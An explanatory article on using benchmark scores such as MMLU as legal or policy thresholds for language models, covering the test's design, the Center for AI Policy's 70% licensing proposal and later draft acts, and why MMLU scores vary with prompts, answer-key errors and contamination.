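# Benchmark scores such as MMLU as targets for policy on language models

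## What is MMLU, and what does it mean to target a benchmark score in policy?

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Researchers at UC Berkeley and three other American universities released it in 2020, and it became one of the most common benchmarks in the field.

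Policymakers care about such tests because a model's capability seems vague, while a benchmark score is a number that legislators can write into a rule. Targeting a benchmark score in policy means making a government's decision, or a company's decision under its own safety policy, depend on that score. One proposal, for example, set a licensing threshold at an MMLU score of 70%.

### How the test works

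Language models overtook people on GLUE, a well-known suite of language tests, within a year of its release, and roughly matched them on its harder successor about a year after that was released. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) then introduced MMLU to test what a model learns during pretraining, when it reads huge amounts of general text. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study. The questions cover 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, professional law, nutrition, computer security and moral disputes. A model's score is based on the 14,079 questions in the test set. Researchers may use another 1,540 to adjust their settings, and five per subject serve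 as worked examples.

A question of this type, invented for illustration, might come under high school macroeconomics:

> A central bank sells government bonds to commercial banks. What is the most likely immediate effect?
>
> (A) Bank reserves fall and short-term interest rates rise.
> (B) Bank reserves rise and short-term interest rates fall.
> (C) The government's tax revenue rises.
> (D) The currency loses half its value.

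The textbook answer is A. In the standard set-up, the model receives a line naming the subject, then the five worked examples with their correct letters, then the new question and the word "Answer". The examples show the model what kind of reply to give but do not retrain it. The testing software then compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. A model that puts 40% on A and 30% on B gets the same point as a model that puts 99% on A. Explanations are not graded, and a wrong answer scores zero. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free-form text is hard to grade and has no standard measure of quality.

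The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model picks the right letter. With four options, random guessing yields about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 43.9% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. This is only a rough guide, because real models often have partial knowledge that rules out an option or two.

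That 43.9% was the result for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. Its smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than chance. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had trained further on other sets of questions, scored higher at the launch, with 48.9%. These figures are averages, and scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

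For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that people without special training, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score for exams with published results (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and what they call an educated guess for the rest. This estimate is best read as a composite of strong candidates in many subjects, since no single expert would know all 57. By mid-2024, leading models scored around 88%, close to the expert estimate, though the test's answer key contains some errors.

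### Four jobs for a score

**Deciding which models a law covers.** The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which can be judged using "indicators and benchmarks", among other means. The article names no benchmark or passing score. The only number it gives is for training compute. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities. The European Commission may supplement the benchmarks later, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that they should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk.

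A threshold of this kind can also change over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. Older models drop out of this definition as newer ones pass them, whereas a fixed score would cover more and more models as the technology improves.

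A **trigger** is a measured value at which a legal duty or a safeguard begins to apply. Many AI companies have written policies around capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that most use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, so that nobody debates it once the results are in.

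Most thresholds are stated in words, but some companies have tried using numbers. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, suggested example thresholds of 15% on a test of practical virology skills, where expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and 65% on a multiple-choice test related to hazardous biological knowledge. It left the real values for a later version. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a criterion from the policy xAI then adopted, which allowed deployment only if a system's rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark stayed below 50%. The company issued a further framework in June 2026.

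**Serving as evidence of compliance.** The law already applies, and the developer uses a score to show that it has met its duties. In China, for example, the national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. To pass, a service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions drawn from a bank of requests it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate sample of 300 legitimate questions. Providers submit compliance documents when they register with the authorities, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains. These scores measure how a service behaves, not how much it knows, so a more capable model won't necessarily score higher. In Europe, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) expects benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk AI systems meet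 the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Officials may want to use benchmarks to track what current models can do. Most benchmarks are public and anyone can repeat them, so they signal the current state of performance to policymakers, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar role. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the center as the federal government's voluntary testing ground for model developers. Voluntary tests can inform officials without imposing duties based on a particular score.

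The same score can serve more than one of these purposes, but the consequences of an error differ. A misleading score in a briefing gives an official a wrong impression, which next month's results may correct, whereas the same score used in a statute determines whether a company needs a licence.

### Proxies, validity and two kinds of error

No exam directly measures danger to the public. A lawmaker who writes a rule around an MMLU score because they fear large-scale harm is using the score as a proxy, a substitute for measuring the danger itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists five questions a policymaker must answer for any such rule, and they apply to test scores as well as to compute: which risks the rule addresses, which models could pose them, what metric identifies those models, at what value of that metric the risks begin, and what the developer must do above that value.

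A hypothetical rule might require a safety report for every model above a set MMLU score. The risk might be misuse by criminals, and the models of concern might be those with wide expert knowledge. MMLU accuracy is the metric, the set score is the threshold, and the report is the requirement. The rule depends on the assumption that models with more of this knowledge are more likely to be dangerous, which MMLU scores alone cannot establish.

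Validity is how far a test score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark study into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim that the researchers make from the result. For MMLU, the phenomenon is broad academic and professional knowledge, the task is answering four-option questions, and the metric is accuracy. The claim varies with the user. Saying that a model knows a lot of undergraduate chemistry stays close to the task, but saying that it could run a laboratory project goes well beyond it and needs its own evidence.

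Two kinds of validity matter especially for law. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of what the test is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast performance later or in other settings. A regulator who uses a test score to trigger a rule relies heavily on predictive validity, because the rule is about what people could do with the model after its release.

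Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures do not show that any particular benchmark is invalid. But according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the evaluation work of the UK's AI Safety Institute are among the arrangements that rely, at some level, on benchmark results being valid.

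When a proxy does not match the real concern, a trigger can cover a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). A model built to help students revise might score very well on MMLU and pose little risk, yet its developer would have to write the report. Conversely, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might have dangerous capabilities despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

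Moving the line trades one error for the other. A higher score spares more harmless models and lets more dangerous ones through; a lower score does the reverse. Only a better proxy reduces both at once. Where the line should sit depends on what each mistake costs, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard rule for a decision to deploy a model. A regulator should allow deployment when

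P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe model ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this permits release whenever the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, the probability that it is unsafe must be no more than about 1%. The same reasoning applies to triggers. When a trigger imposes only a light duty, such as a short report, a false positive does little harm and the regulator can set a low threshold. False positives do much more harm when the duty keeps a product off the market for a year.

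### Answering a question and carrying out a task

MMLU tests a model on one answer at a time. But developers increasingly use models as agents, which means they connect the model to tools and let it take many steps toward a goal, such as fixing a software bug.

Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount twice because of a bug in its code. An examiner could turn this into a multiple-choice question by printing the faulty code, listing four possible changes and asking which one fixes the bug. The examiner has then already found the right code among hundreds of files, worked out what is wrong with it and written a correct repair, which the model only has to recognise. An agent given only the customer's complaint has to find, diagnose and fix the bug itself.

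1. It reads the complaint and searches the shop's files for the code that handles discounts.
2. It starts a test copy of the shop and repeats what the customer did. At first nothing goes wrong. When it presses the back button during checkout, the second discount appears.
3. It follows the code through that sequence and finds that the program adds the discount again each time the payment page loads.
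4. It edits the file so that the program checks for an existing discount first.
5. It runs the project's automated tests, and two of them fail, because the gift-voucher code relied on the old behaviour.
6. It revises the edit, runs all the tests again, repeats the customer's actions once more and submits the change with a short explanation.

Knowledge helps at every stage, but so do other abilities, such as keeping track of the goal, choosing what to look at next, and noticing that something has failed. Errors can also build up. An agent that got each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and never caught its own mistakes, would finish the task only about 36% of the time. That estimate can be too low when an agent gets feedback, such as the failing tests in step 5, because it then has a chance to recover.

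A language model can know a rule and still fail to apply it, even within a single prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could correctly state the order of operations in arithmetic but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3. Current models get such sums right, but the distinction between knowing a rule and using it also applies to tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

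An agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the shop example, the harness lets the model open files, run the test copy and see the results, and it limits how many steps the model may take. If the model cannot run the tests, it gets no information about the gift vouchers. The score on an agent test therefore depends on both the model and its harness, whereas an MMLU run needs little more than five worked examples and a way to read off the letter of the model's answer.

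## What happened when a 70% MMLU score was proposed as a licensing line?

The proposal to require a licence at 70% on MMLU came from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy organisation concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from AI. In its introductory post on LessWrong, the Center for AI Policy (2023) called for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license the development of "frontier AI". Developers would also face strict liability for severe harms, so they would have to pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. CAIP said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, but readers who looked up its definition of frontier AI disagreed.

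Under the draft, a model counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria. According to those readers, one criterion was a score of 70% on MMLU. By the rough formula given earlier for correcting for guessing, a model with that score knows about 60% of the answers. Other criteria covered training cost, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data, with a threshold of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

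In a rule of this form, the widest criterion determines how many models the law covers. One commenter pointed out that the token criterion covered every version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The smaller versions would have needed a licence whatever they scored on MMLU. Another commenter listed Falcon, MPT, StarCoder and several other open models that the criterion also covered.

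### Why 70%?

The user 1a3orn asked how CAIP had arrived at 70%. Thomas Larsen, CAIP's executive director and a former technical AI safety researcher, replied that the law needed a concrete definition of frontier AI. He wanted one wide enough to give the authority legal power over any model that might cause a catastrophe, though he thought probably no existing model could. He did not claim the line separated safe models from dangerous ones.

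Larsen proposed 70% because it was just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open model. He saw little point in regulating anything weaker, because people who wanted such a model could use Llama 2. A stronger model would give people something they did not already have, and he thought someone could plausibly develop it into something dangerous. He added that better open models would probably come out before any bill passed, in which case the line could go up.

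Regulating only what goes beyond what is already public is a sound principle for choosing a number, but it makes 70% valid only until the next strong open release. Applied to MMLU, it also exempts a specialised model that scores below Llama 2 overall but knows far more virology. Llama 2 was only 1.1 points below the line, or about 155 of the 14,079 test questions, so a modest improvement in subjects such as law and history would be enough to cross it.

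Larsen's other defence was that the authority could review any model above the line but would let many through. He had deliberately set the line "well before catastrophe", because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. How well this defence works depends on how burdensome the review would be.

### Was the line too low?

Some of the objections would have lost their force if CAIP had kept MMLU and picked a higher number.

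Bleys, another commenter, wrote that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually to adapt it to a particular use, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. This was a problem for CAIP's reasoning because Larsen had placed the line just above the best open model, using the score of Llama 2 as Meta released it. If Bleys was right, the best open models were already above the line.

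Another comment put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 70% as well, and called it very far from posing a risk of catastrophe. CAIP seems to have had stronger systems in mind. In October 2023, its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed a Senate proposal to license advanced general-purpose models "like GPT-4". Bleys put GPT-4 at 89%, with well-crafted prompts and an adjustment for errors in the test, so a line at 80% would have separated it from GPT-3.5.

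One commenter defended the low line and asked what "very far" meant. GPT-3.5 might be far from catastrophe in capability but still fairly close in computing power. The commenter gave a 5% chance that a model trained with only 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.5 would pose a risk of catastrophe. Someone who takes that chance seriously will want the authority to exist early, even if it spends its first years reviewing harmless models.

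1a3orn thought that those early years would ruin the agency. If it examined each of the thousands of applications properly, everyone would come to hate it and politicians would abolish it at the first opportunity. It could instead become a rubber stamp. It might even be too strict and too lax at once, as 1a3orn believed the US Food and Drug Administration is when it approves useless products and blocks useful ones. On this view, the low threshold is a mistake even for people who care only about AI takeover, because the one dangerous application would arrive among many harmless ones.

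One commenter in the discussion searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and got 3,276 results. The commenter understood the draft to require a government review of each. If a review took one official two working days, reviewing these models alone would take that official about 30 years. 1a3orn guessed that 99.99% of what the agency dealt with would have nothing to do with existential risk. That was more rhetoric than estimate, but taken literally it means that, on average, fewer than one of the 3,276 models would be relevant to that risk.

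Raising the threshold would have helped only temporarily. Some fine-tuned models were already above 70%, and Bleys expected Llama models to pass 80% within six months and predicted that any line based on MMLU would be "very quickly outmoded". By mid-2024, less than a year after CAIP proposed the 70% line, the leading models scored about 18 points above it.

Bleys suggested setting the line as a percentage of the best model's performance, which combined indices make easier. A government agency would choose the metrics and set the percentage once a year, after consulting the large laboratories, academics and open-source developers.

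Another participant worried about drift in the opposite direction. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today, and that better algorithms halve the number needed each year. After ten years, about 10^24 operations would be enough to train an equally dangerous model. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss more and more dangerous models, so the participant proposed halving it each year. CAIP could have argued that test scores have an advantage here, because if a better algorithm makes a model more knowledgeable, its MMLU score goes up and no one has to estimate how much the algorithm helped.

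### Was MMLU the wrong thing to measure?

Bleys also objected to using MMLU at any threshold, arguing that the language models of 2023 could not plan or pursue objectives by themselves and that regulators should look for those abilities instead.

Bleys was wrong about part of this argument, which held that autonomous systems would require major breakthroughs and a new kind of model. Developers now use language models as agents. The criticism of MMLU still holds, because the test doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a plan and so would have been a poor way to detect that change.

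The 70% line also posed a timing problem, because CAIP wanted large training runs to require approval, and a model has no MMLU score until its developer has trained it. The developer can forecast the score from earlier models, but the forecast may be off by more than the 1.1 points that separated Llama 2 from the line. However, developers know roughly how much money and computing power a run will take, because they have to book the machines in advance.

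Several commenters therefore preferred thresholds based on inputs, such as money or computation. Bleys favoured a threshold of $10 million in training costs, lowered each year. Someone replied that better chips and algorithms would keep making training cheaper, and proposed counting operations instead, with an adjustment for algorithmic progress. Another suggestion was to regulate organisations rather than individual models, covering any that allocate more than $100 million to computing for AI research. OpenAI had spent more than $400 million on compute in 2022, so this rule would have covered the large laboratories but not hobbyists. It would also have missed a dangerous model fine-tuned by a small group, which was one of Larsen's concerns about people building on open models.

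Other criticisms would apply to a licence triggered by any measure. Opponents argued that the government could not enforce a licence for fine-tuning without monitoring everyone's computers. One predicted that OpenAI and similar companies would ignore the rules and pay the fines, while small developers stopped work and waited for permission. 1a3orn suggested that language models may be among the safest ways to build agents, in which case restricting them would push developers towards less safe methods.

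Raemon, another participant, suspected that the argument about thresholds was really about whether AI threatened humanity, which most of the critics, as far as Raemon could tell, did not believe. That disagreement would affect a threshold on any scale. Two people who agree entirely about what an MMLU score measures will still accept very different numbers of needless reviews if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Better tests could reduce the number of needless reviews, but they would not settle that disagreement.

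### What CAIP conceded

Larsen conceded several points during the discussion. He removed the criterion on training data and promised to exempt existing open models, since he agreed that nobody could take them back. He also planned to recommend tiers, so that developers of less worrying models would have to report to the government but would not need a licence. He pointed to a fast-track exemption for models that technically met the definition but were clearly not dangerous.

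CAIP also changed its claim about who would be affected, now saying that only a few technical laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated. A critic correctly answered that this second group contained many thousands of people, and that users had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 model more than 500,000 times. Larsen was also right that most AI development involves other things, such as image classifiers, weather forecasting and self-driving cars.

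These concessions mostly made false positives rarer or less burdensome. Dropping the data criterion excluded many small models, and the tiers and the fast track lightened the duty on others. The exemption for existing models covered the 3,276 on Hugging Face but left the status of models derived from them unclear. A student who fine-tuned Llama 2 the following year and gained two points on MMLU would have made a new model above the line. Larsen wanted to stop people from advancing the frontier of open models, so he might have considered this a correct result, or at least a case for the fast track to handle.

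He did not replace MMLU. He described the threshold as "a work in progress" and expected significant revisions, but nobody in the exchange directly answered the objection that a knowledge test was the wrong instrument. Removing the data criterion made the test score matter more, because fewer other criteria could bring a model under the law.

### The 2024 model act

In the spring of 2024, CAIP published model legislation called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Model legislation is a full draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to borrow from. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the act section by section in *RTFB*.

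The act sorts AI systems into four tiers, from low concern to extremely high concern. Initially, a system is of low concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. A system that used 10^24 or more is of medium concern, unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier.

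The act applies benchmarks to its second tier, medium-concern systems, which developers must test every month. If a system reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in the act, the developer must stop training and report to a new federal agency. The system then counts as high concern and needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the deployment.

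Here is how that might go for an invented company planning a run of 3 × 10^24 operations:

1. The company registers its plan before it starts, including the maximum compute, the purpose of the system and the location of the machines.
2. After a month of training, the best result on any listed benchmark is 58%, and training continues.
3. After two months the best result is 74%, and training continues again.
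4. After three months one benchmark comes out at 81%, with all the others below 70%. The company stops training and reports the result.
5. It applies for a training permit. Three officials, drawn at random and advised by private technical evaluators, review the application, which the act expects to take up to 60 days.

This arrangement partly fixes the timing problem in the 2023 draft. Whether the company has to test depends on compute, which it can estimate in advance, and the scores come from the model during training. But Mowshowitz noticed that the registration form also asks for the system's final benchmark scores, and he found it odd to request these before training has begun. A model can also go some way past the line between monthly tests, as it could have in the third month of the example.

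Because the limit applies to a score of 80% on "any one" benchmark, the easiest benchmark on the list will usually be the real trigger. This rule catches a model with a single dangerous skill even if its average score is mediocre, but one easy test is enough to stop harmless models. An 80% line on MMLU would have been about eight points below the scores of the leading models of mid-2024.

Companies normally try to score as high as they can on benchmarks, but a company that would have to halt at 80% would rather score 79%. The drafters foresaw this. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's review with readers' comments, the act makes it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score intentionally to avoid scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application. Either way,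 a prosecutor would have to prove intent, and a developer can have innocent reasons for leaving certain material out of training.

The act also provides for revising its thresholds, a need the 2023 discussion had shown. By 1 September each year, the agency's head must check whether the thresholds for high concern are still adequate and correct any that are not. Mowshowitz objected that this works in only one direction, and argued that the head should also check whether each threshold is still necessary and relax any that no longer make sense. A commenter on the review called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but had to justify making them easier. Courts would likewise need clear and convincing evidence that it was safe to set aside a stricter definition before they could do so.

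A rule that makes the threshold easier to tighten than to loosen is wrong for a benchmark. Scores keep rising, so the threshold will most often need to be raised, which loosens it. Such a rule suits a compute threshold much better because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, as noted in the 2023 exchange.

Mowshowitz viewed the bill favorably overall. He agreed that oversight should grow as systems reach capability thresholds and called the text serious and thoughtful, but he considered the 10^24 figure too low and feared that the costs would come too early. He quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Chilson objected to the agency's powers, so better benchmarks would not have satisfied him.

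The review also discusses Larsen's original reason for using a number, which was that the law needs something concrete. Mowshowitz thought companies could too easily get round purely technical requirements, while officials with discretion could adapt but might favour insiders or punish people they disliked. The 2024 act uses both approaches. Compute and benchmark scores determine which systems need a permit, and officials then weigh the application against broad criteria that include the applicant's reputation.

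At about the same time, California legislators were working on a bill that combined compute and benchmark performance differently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that one could reasonably expect to perform similarly on "commonly used benchmarks". This version set no fixed score, so it would not have gone out of date as CAIP's 70% did, but developers would have had to work out which benchmarks counted and how similar the performance had to be.

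### The 2025 model act

CAIP's next draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, was much narrower in scope. According to the announcement by the Center for AI Policy (2025), it applies only to the largest general-purpose systems, and exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. The spending threshold is 100 times the $10 million that Bleys had thought reasonable in 2023. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit.

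A spending threshold of this size answers nearly every objection that the 70% line was too low. No student or hobbyist spends $1 billion on training, and a company knows its budget before it starts. The exemption for narrow AI is more open to objection. Jules Robins, a reader of the 2024 bill whom Mowshowitz quotes, had warned that a powerful model built for a narrow task may acquire broad abilities in the process. His example was forecasting supply and demand, which a system does best if it can predict a great deal about the world.

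Spending is also no better a measure of danger than an exam score. Under the 2025 act it only determines which developers must hire auditors, and the auditors judge the safeguards. But systems below the spending threshold need no audit, and as training gets cheaper, more capable systems will fall below it, whereas a fixed MMLU score would cover more systems over time. A system that cost $1.2 billion one year may cost $800 million a year or two later, and the second developer to build it would then be exempt.

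## How exact is an MMLU score, and would it hold up in a rule?

A model's MMLU score depends on who runs the test and how they set it up. A different prompt or different testing software can move the score by five points or more, while chance moves it by less than a point. A legal threshold of 70%, like the one in CAIP's 2023 draft, therefore works less well than it would if each model had a single score.

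Chance matters little because MMLU is so long. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues had collected another 14,000 questions of the same kind. A model that scored 70% on the first set would probably score slightly more or less on the second. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's average over all such questions:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0039, or 0.39 percentage points.

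The score will be within 0.8 points of that average about 95% of the time. Llama 2's 68.9% was nearly three standard errors below the line, so an unlucky choice of questions is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

### Errors in the questions

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. The 14 checkers first asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. They traced the question to its source where they could.

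"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The answer key is plainly wrong for 1.42% of questions, 2.47% are unclear, and 1.54% have more than one correct option. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the test doesn't include. In a formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they are the same statement.

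The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. The checkers found them in 57% of the virology questions, 26% of those on logical fallacies, 25% in college chemistry and 18% in professional law, but in none of the questions they sampled from nine other subjects. Errors in professional law affect the overall score most because the subject has 1,534 questions. At a rate of 18%, about 276 of those are flawed, which is roughly 30% of all the flawed questions in the test.

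Gema and colleagues checked the questions for errors themselves, and some of their decisions were matters of judgement. When three of them marked the same questions in five error-prone subjects, they agreed well on which had errors, though less well in virology than in chemistry.

The errors put a soft ceiling on the score. A model that answers every sound question correctly, and matches the key on a quarter of the flawed ones, gets

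93.51% + 6.49% / 4 ≈ 95.1%.

A model could do better than this, because some unclear questions still have an obvious intended answer. On the same assumptions, a model needs to answer 73.1% of the sound questions correctly to score 70% overall. That three-point gap is about the same for every model, so a regulator who knew about it could allow for it when setting a threshold.

A rule based on scores in individual subjects would be less reliable. A regulator worried about biological weapons might look first at virology. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, scored 60% on the full set of virology questions but 91% on the sound ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 57% to 93%, and from sixteenth place to joint first. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, so the gap between 91% and 93% is a single question and the change in rank is less significant than it looks. But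 a regulator relying on the original scores would have badly underestimated what all these models knew about viruses.

### One model, several scores

Developers usually publish their own MMLU results, and they don't all run the test in the same way. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models using HELM, Stanford's open evaluation software, with the same five worked examples per subject for every model. Fourteen of their scores differed from the published ones by more than a point, and the largest difference was 5.0 points. These are five of the models near 70%:

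| Model | Published score | HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 67.6% | 68.6% |

If a rule set its licensing threshold at 70% on MMLU, Claude Instant would have needed a licence based on its developer's score but not on Stanford's. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored exactly 70% in Stanford's test, and another research team had measured it at 65.2%.

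All eight closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by about three points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 16 came within two points of the published figure. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their scores, and HELM's standard prompt may also have suited their models badly. Anthropic's interface rejected the prompt's format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Some companies had also tested internal versions that nobody else could use.

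MMLU has no single standard software implementation. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of the same questions, from Berkeley, Stanford and the research group EleutherAI. The original method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the four answer letters. Mai and Liang instead read the letter that the model wrote, because many companies' services no longer provide those probabilities. If a statute required the original method, outsiders could not apply it to the models behind those services.

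Letting a model reason before it answers can affect the score more than any of this. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% with such a method and 83.7% with the usual five examples. The difference is nearly 900 questions, about 20 times the standard error at that level. Both figures are correct, so a law with a threshold of 85% would have to specify which one counts.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested this sensitivity on a larger scale. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests under 26 set-ups. The set-ups varied the order of the options, the wording and labels of the prompt, and whether the software read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities it gave to each answer text. One model, Gemma 4 31B, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Nine of the 12 models would have been above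 a 70% threshold in at least one set-up and below it in another.

A careful regulator would face smaller swings than these, because a rule could exclude the method that produced the lowest scores. That method compares probabilities, and some evaluators consider it unsuitable for chat models. But even a seemingly trivial change, labelling the options with digits instead of letters, changed which model came first, whatever order the options were in.

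Stable answers don't show that a prompt has brought out what a model knows, so a regulator who chooses a prompt because it gives stable answers may not get the right one. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that, on MMLU, one prompt design made a GPT model much less sensitive to the order of the options without clearly improving its accuracy. Another made a Qwen model much less accurate, with no clear change in its sensitivity to order.

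Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that prompts typically matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. One such model's average score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, ranged from 74% to 80% under different settings. Epoch could not distinguish these differences from chance, because the test has only 198 questions and a standard error of about three points at this level. MMLU has 70 times as many questions, so a six-point difference there would be far too large to attribute to chance.

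### Has the model seen the questions?

Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's questions from public websites, and developers train models on much of the public web. When test questions or answers appear in the training data, which is called contamination, they can raise a model's score without giving it any knowledge beyond the test.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows an MMLU question that appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data for Llama models. Another question appears without its options or answer, which is less serious but may still help. Gema and colleagues found that models mostly did worse on flawed questions, but did as well or better on them in professional law and formal logic. A model that reasons correctly shouldn't match a wrong answer key very often, so some models may have memorised the key.

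It is harder to establish how much contamination adds to the overall score. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, reports that including full test sets late in training had a substantial impact on the final results. Accidental exposure may matter much less. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers searched a training set for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its options, and removed the matching text. A model trained on the cleaned data performed no worse. The search could have missed reworded copies, but the result is good evidence that a decent MMLU score doesn't depend on copied questions.

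Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote *MMLU-CF*, a replacement test designed to avoid contamination. They collected questions from more than 1,000 websites, reworded them, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test. The 14.6-point drop can't be attributed entirely to memorisation, because Zhao and colleagues also chose harder questions on purpose.

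Comparing models with each other is more informative, since they all faced the same harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.3 points above Llama 3 70B on MMLU but 0.1 points below it on the new test. The later model may have seen more MMLU material, or its developers may have tuned it for questions in that style. Differences in how testers ran MMLU on the two models could also explain part of the gap.

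Developers could settle some of these doubts by publishing how much their training data overlaps with the tests. A study cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* found that they had done so for only nine of 30 models.

### Little room at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Zhao and colleagues put the leading models of early to mid-2024 at 86% to 88% on MMLU. That two-point range is narrower than the five-point differences Mai and Liang found between two tests of the same model.

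Because of saturation, a fixed line at 70% no longer separates leading models from ordinary ones. In Parupudi's main set-up, eight of the 12 open models scored above 70% on the mixed set of questions, including one with only 4 billion parameters. Flawed questions make it harder to fix this by raising the line. If a model scores 90% and matches the answer key on a quarter of the flawed questions, flaws in the test account for 4.9 of the ten points it lost.

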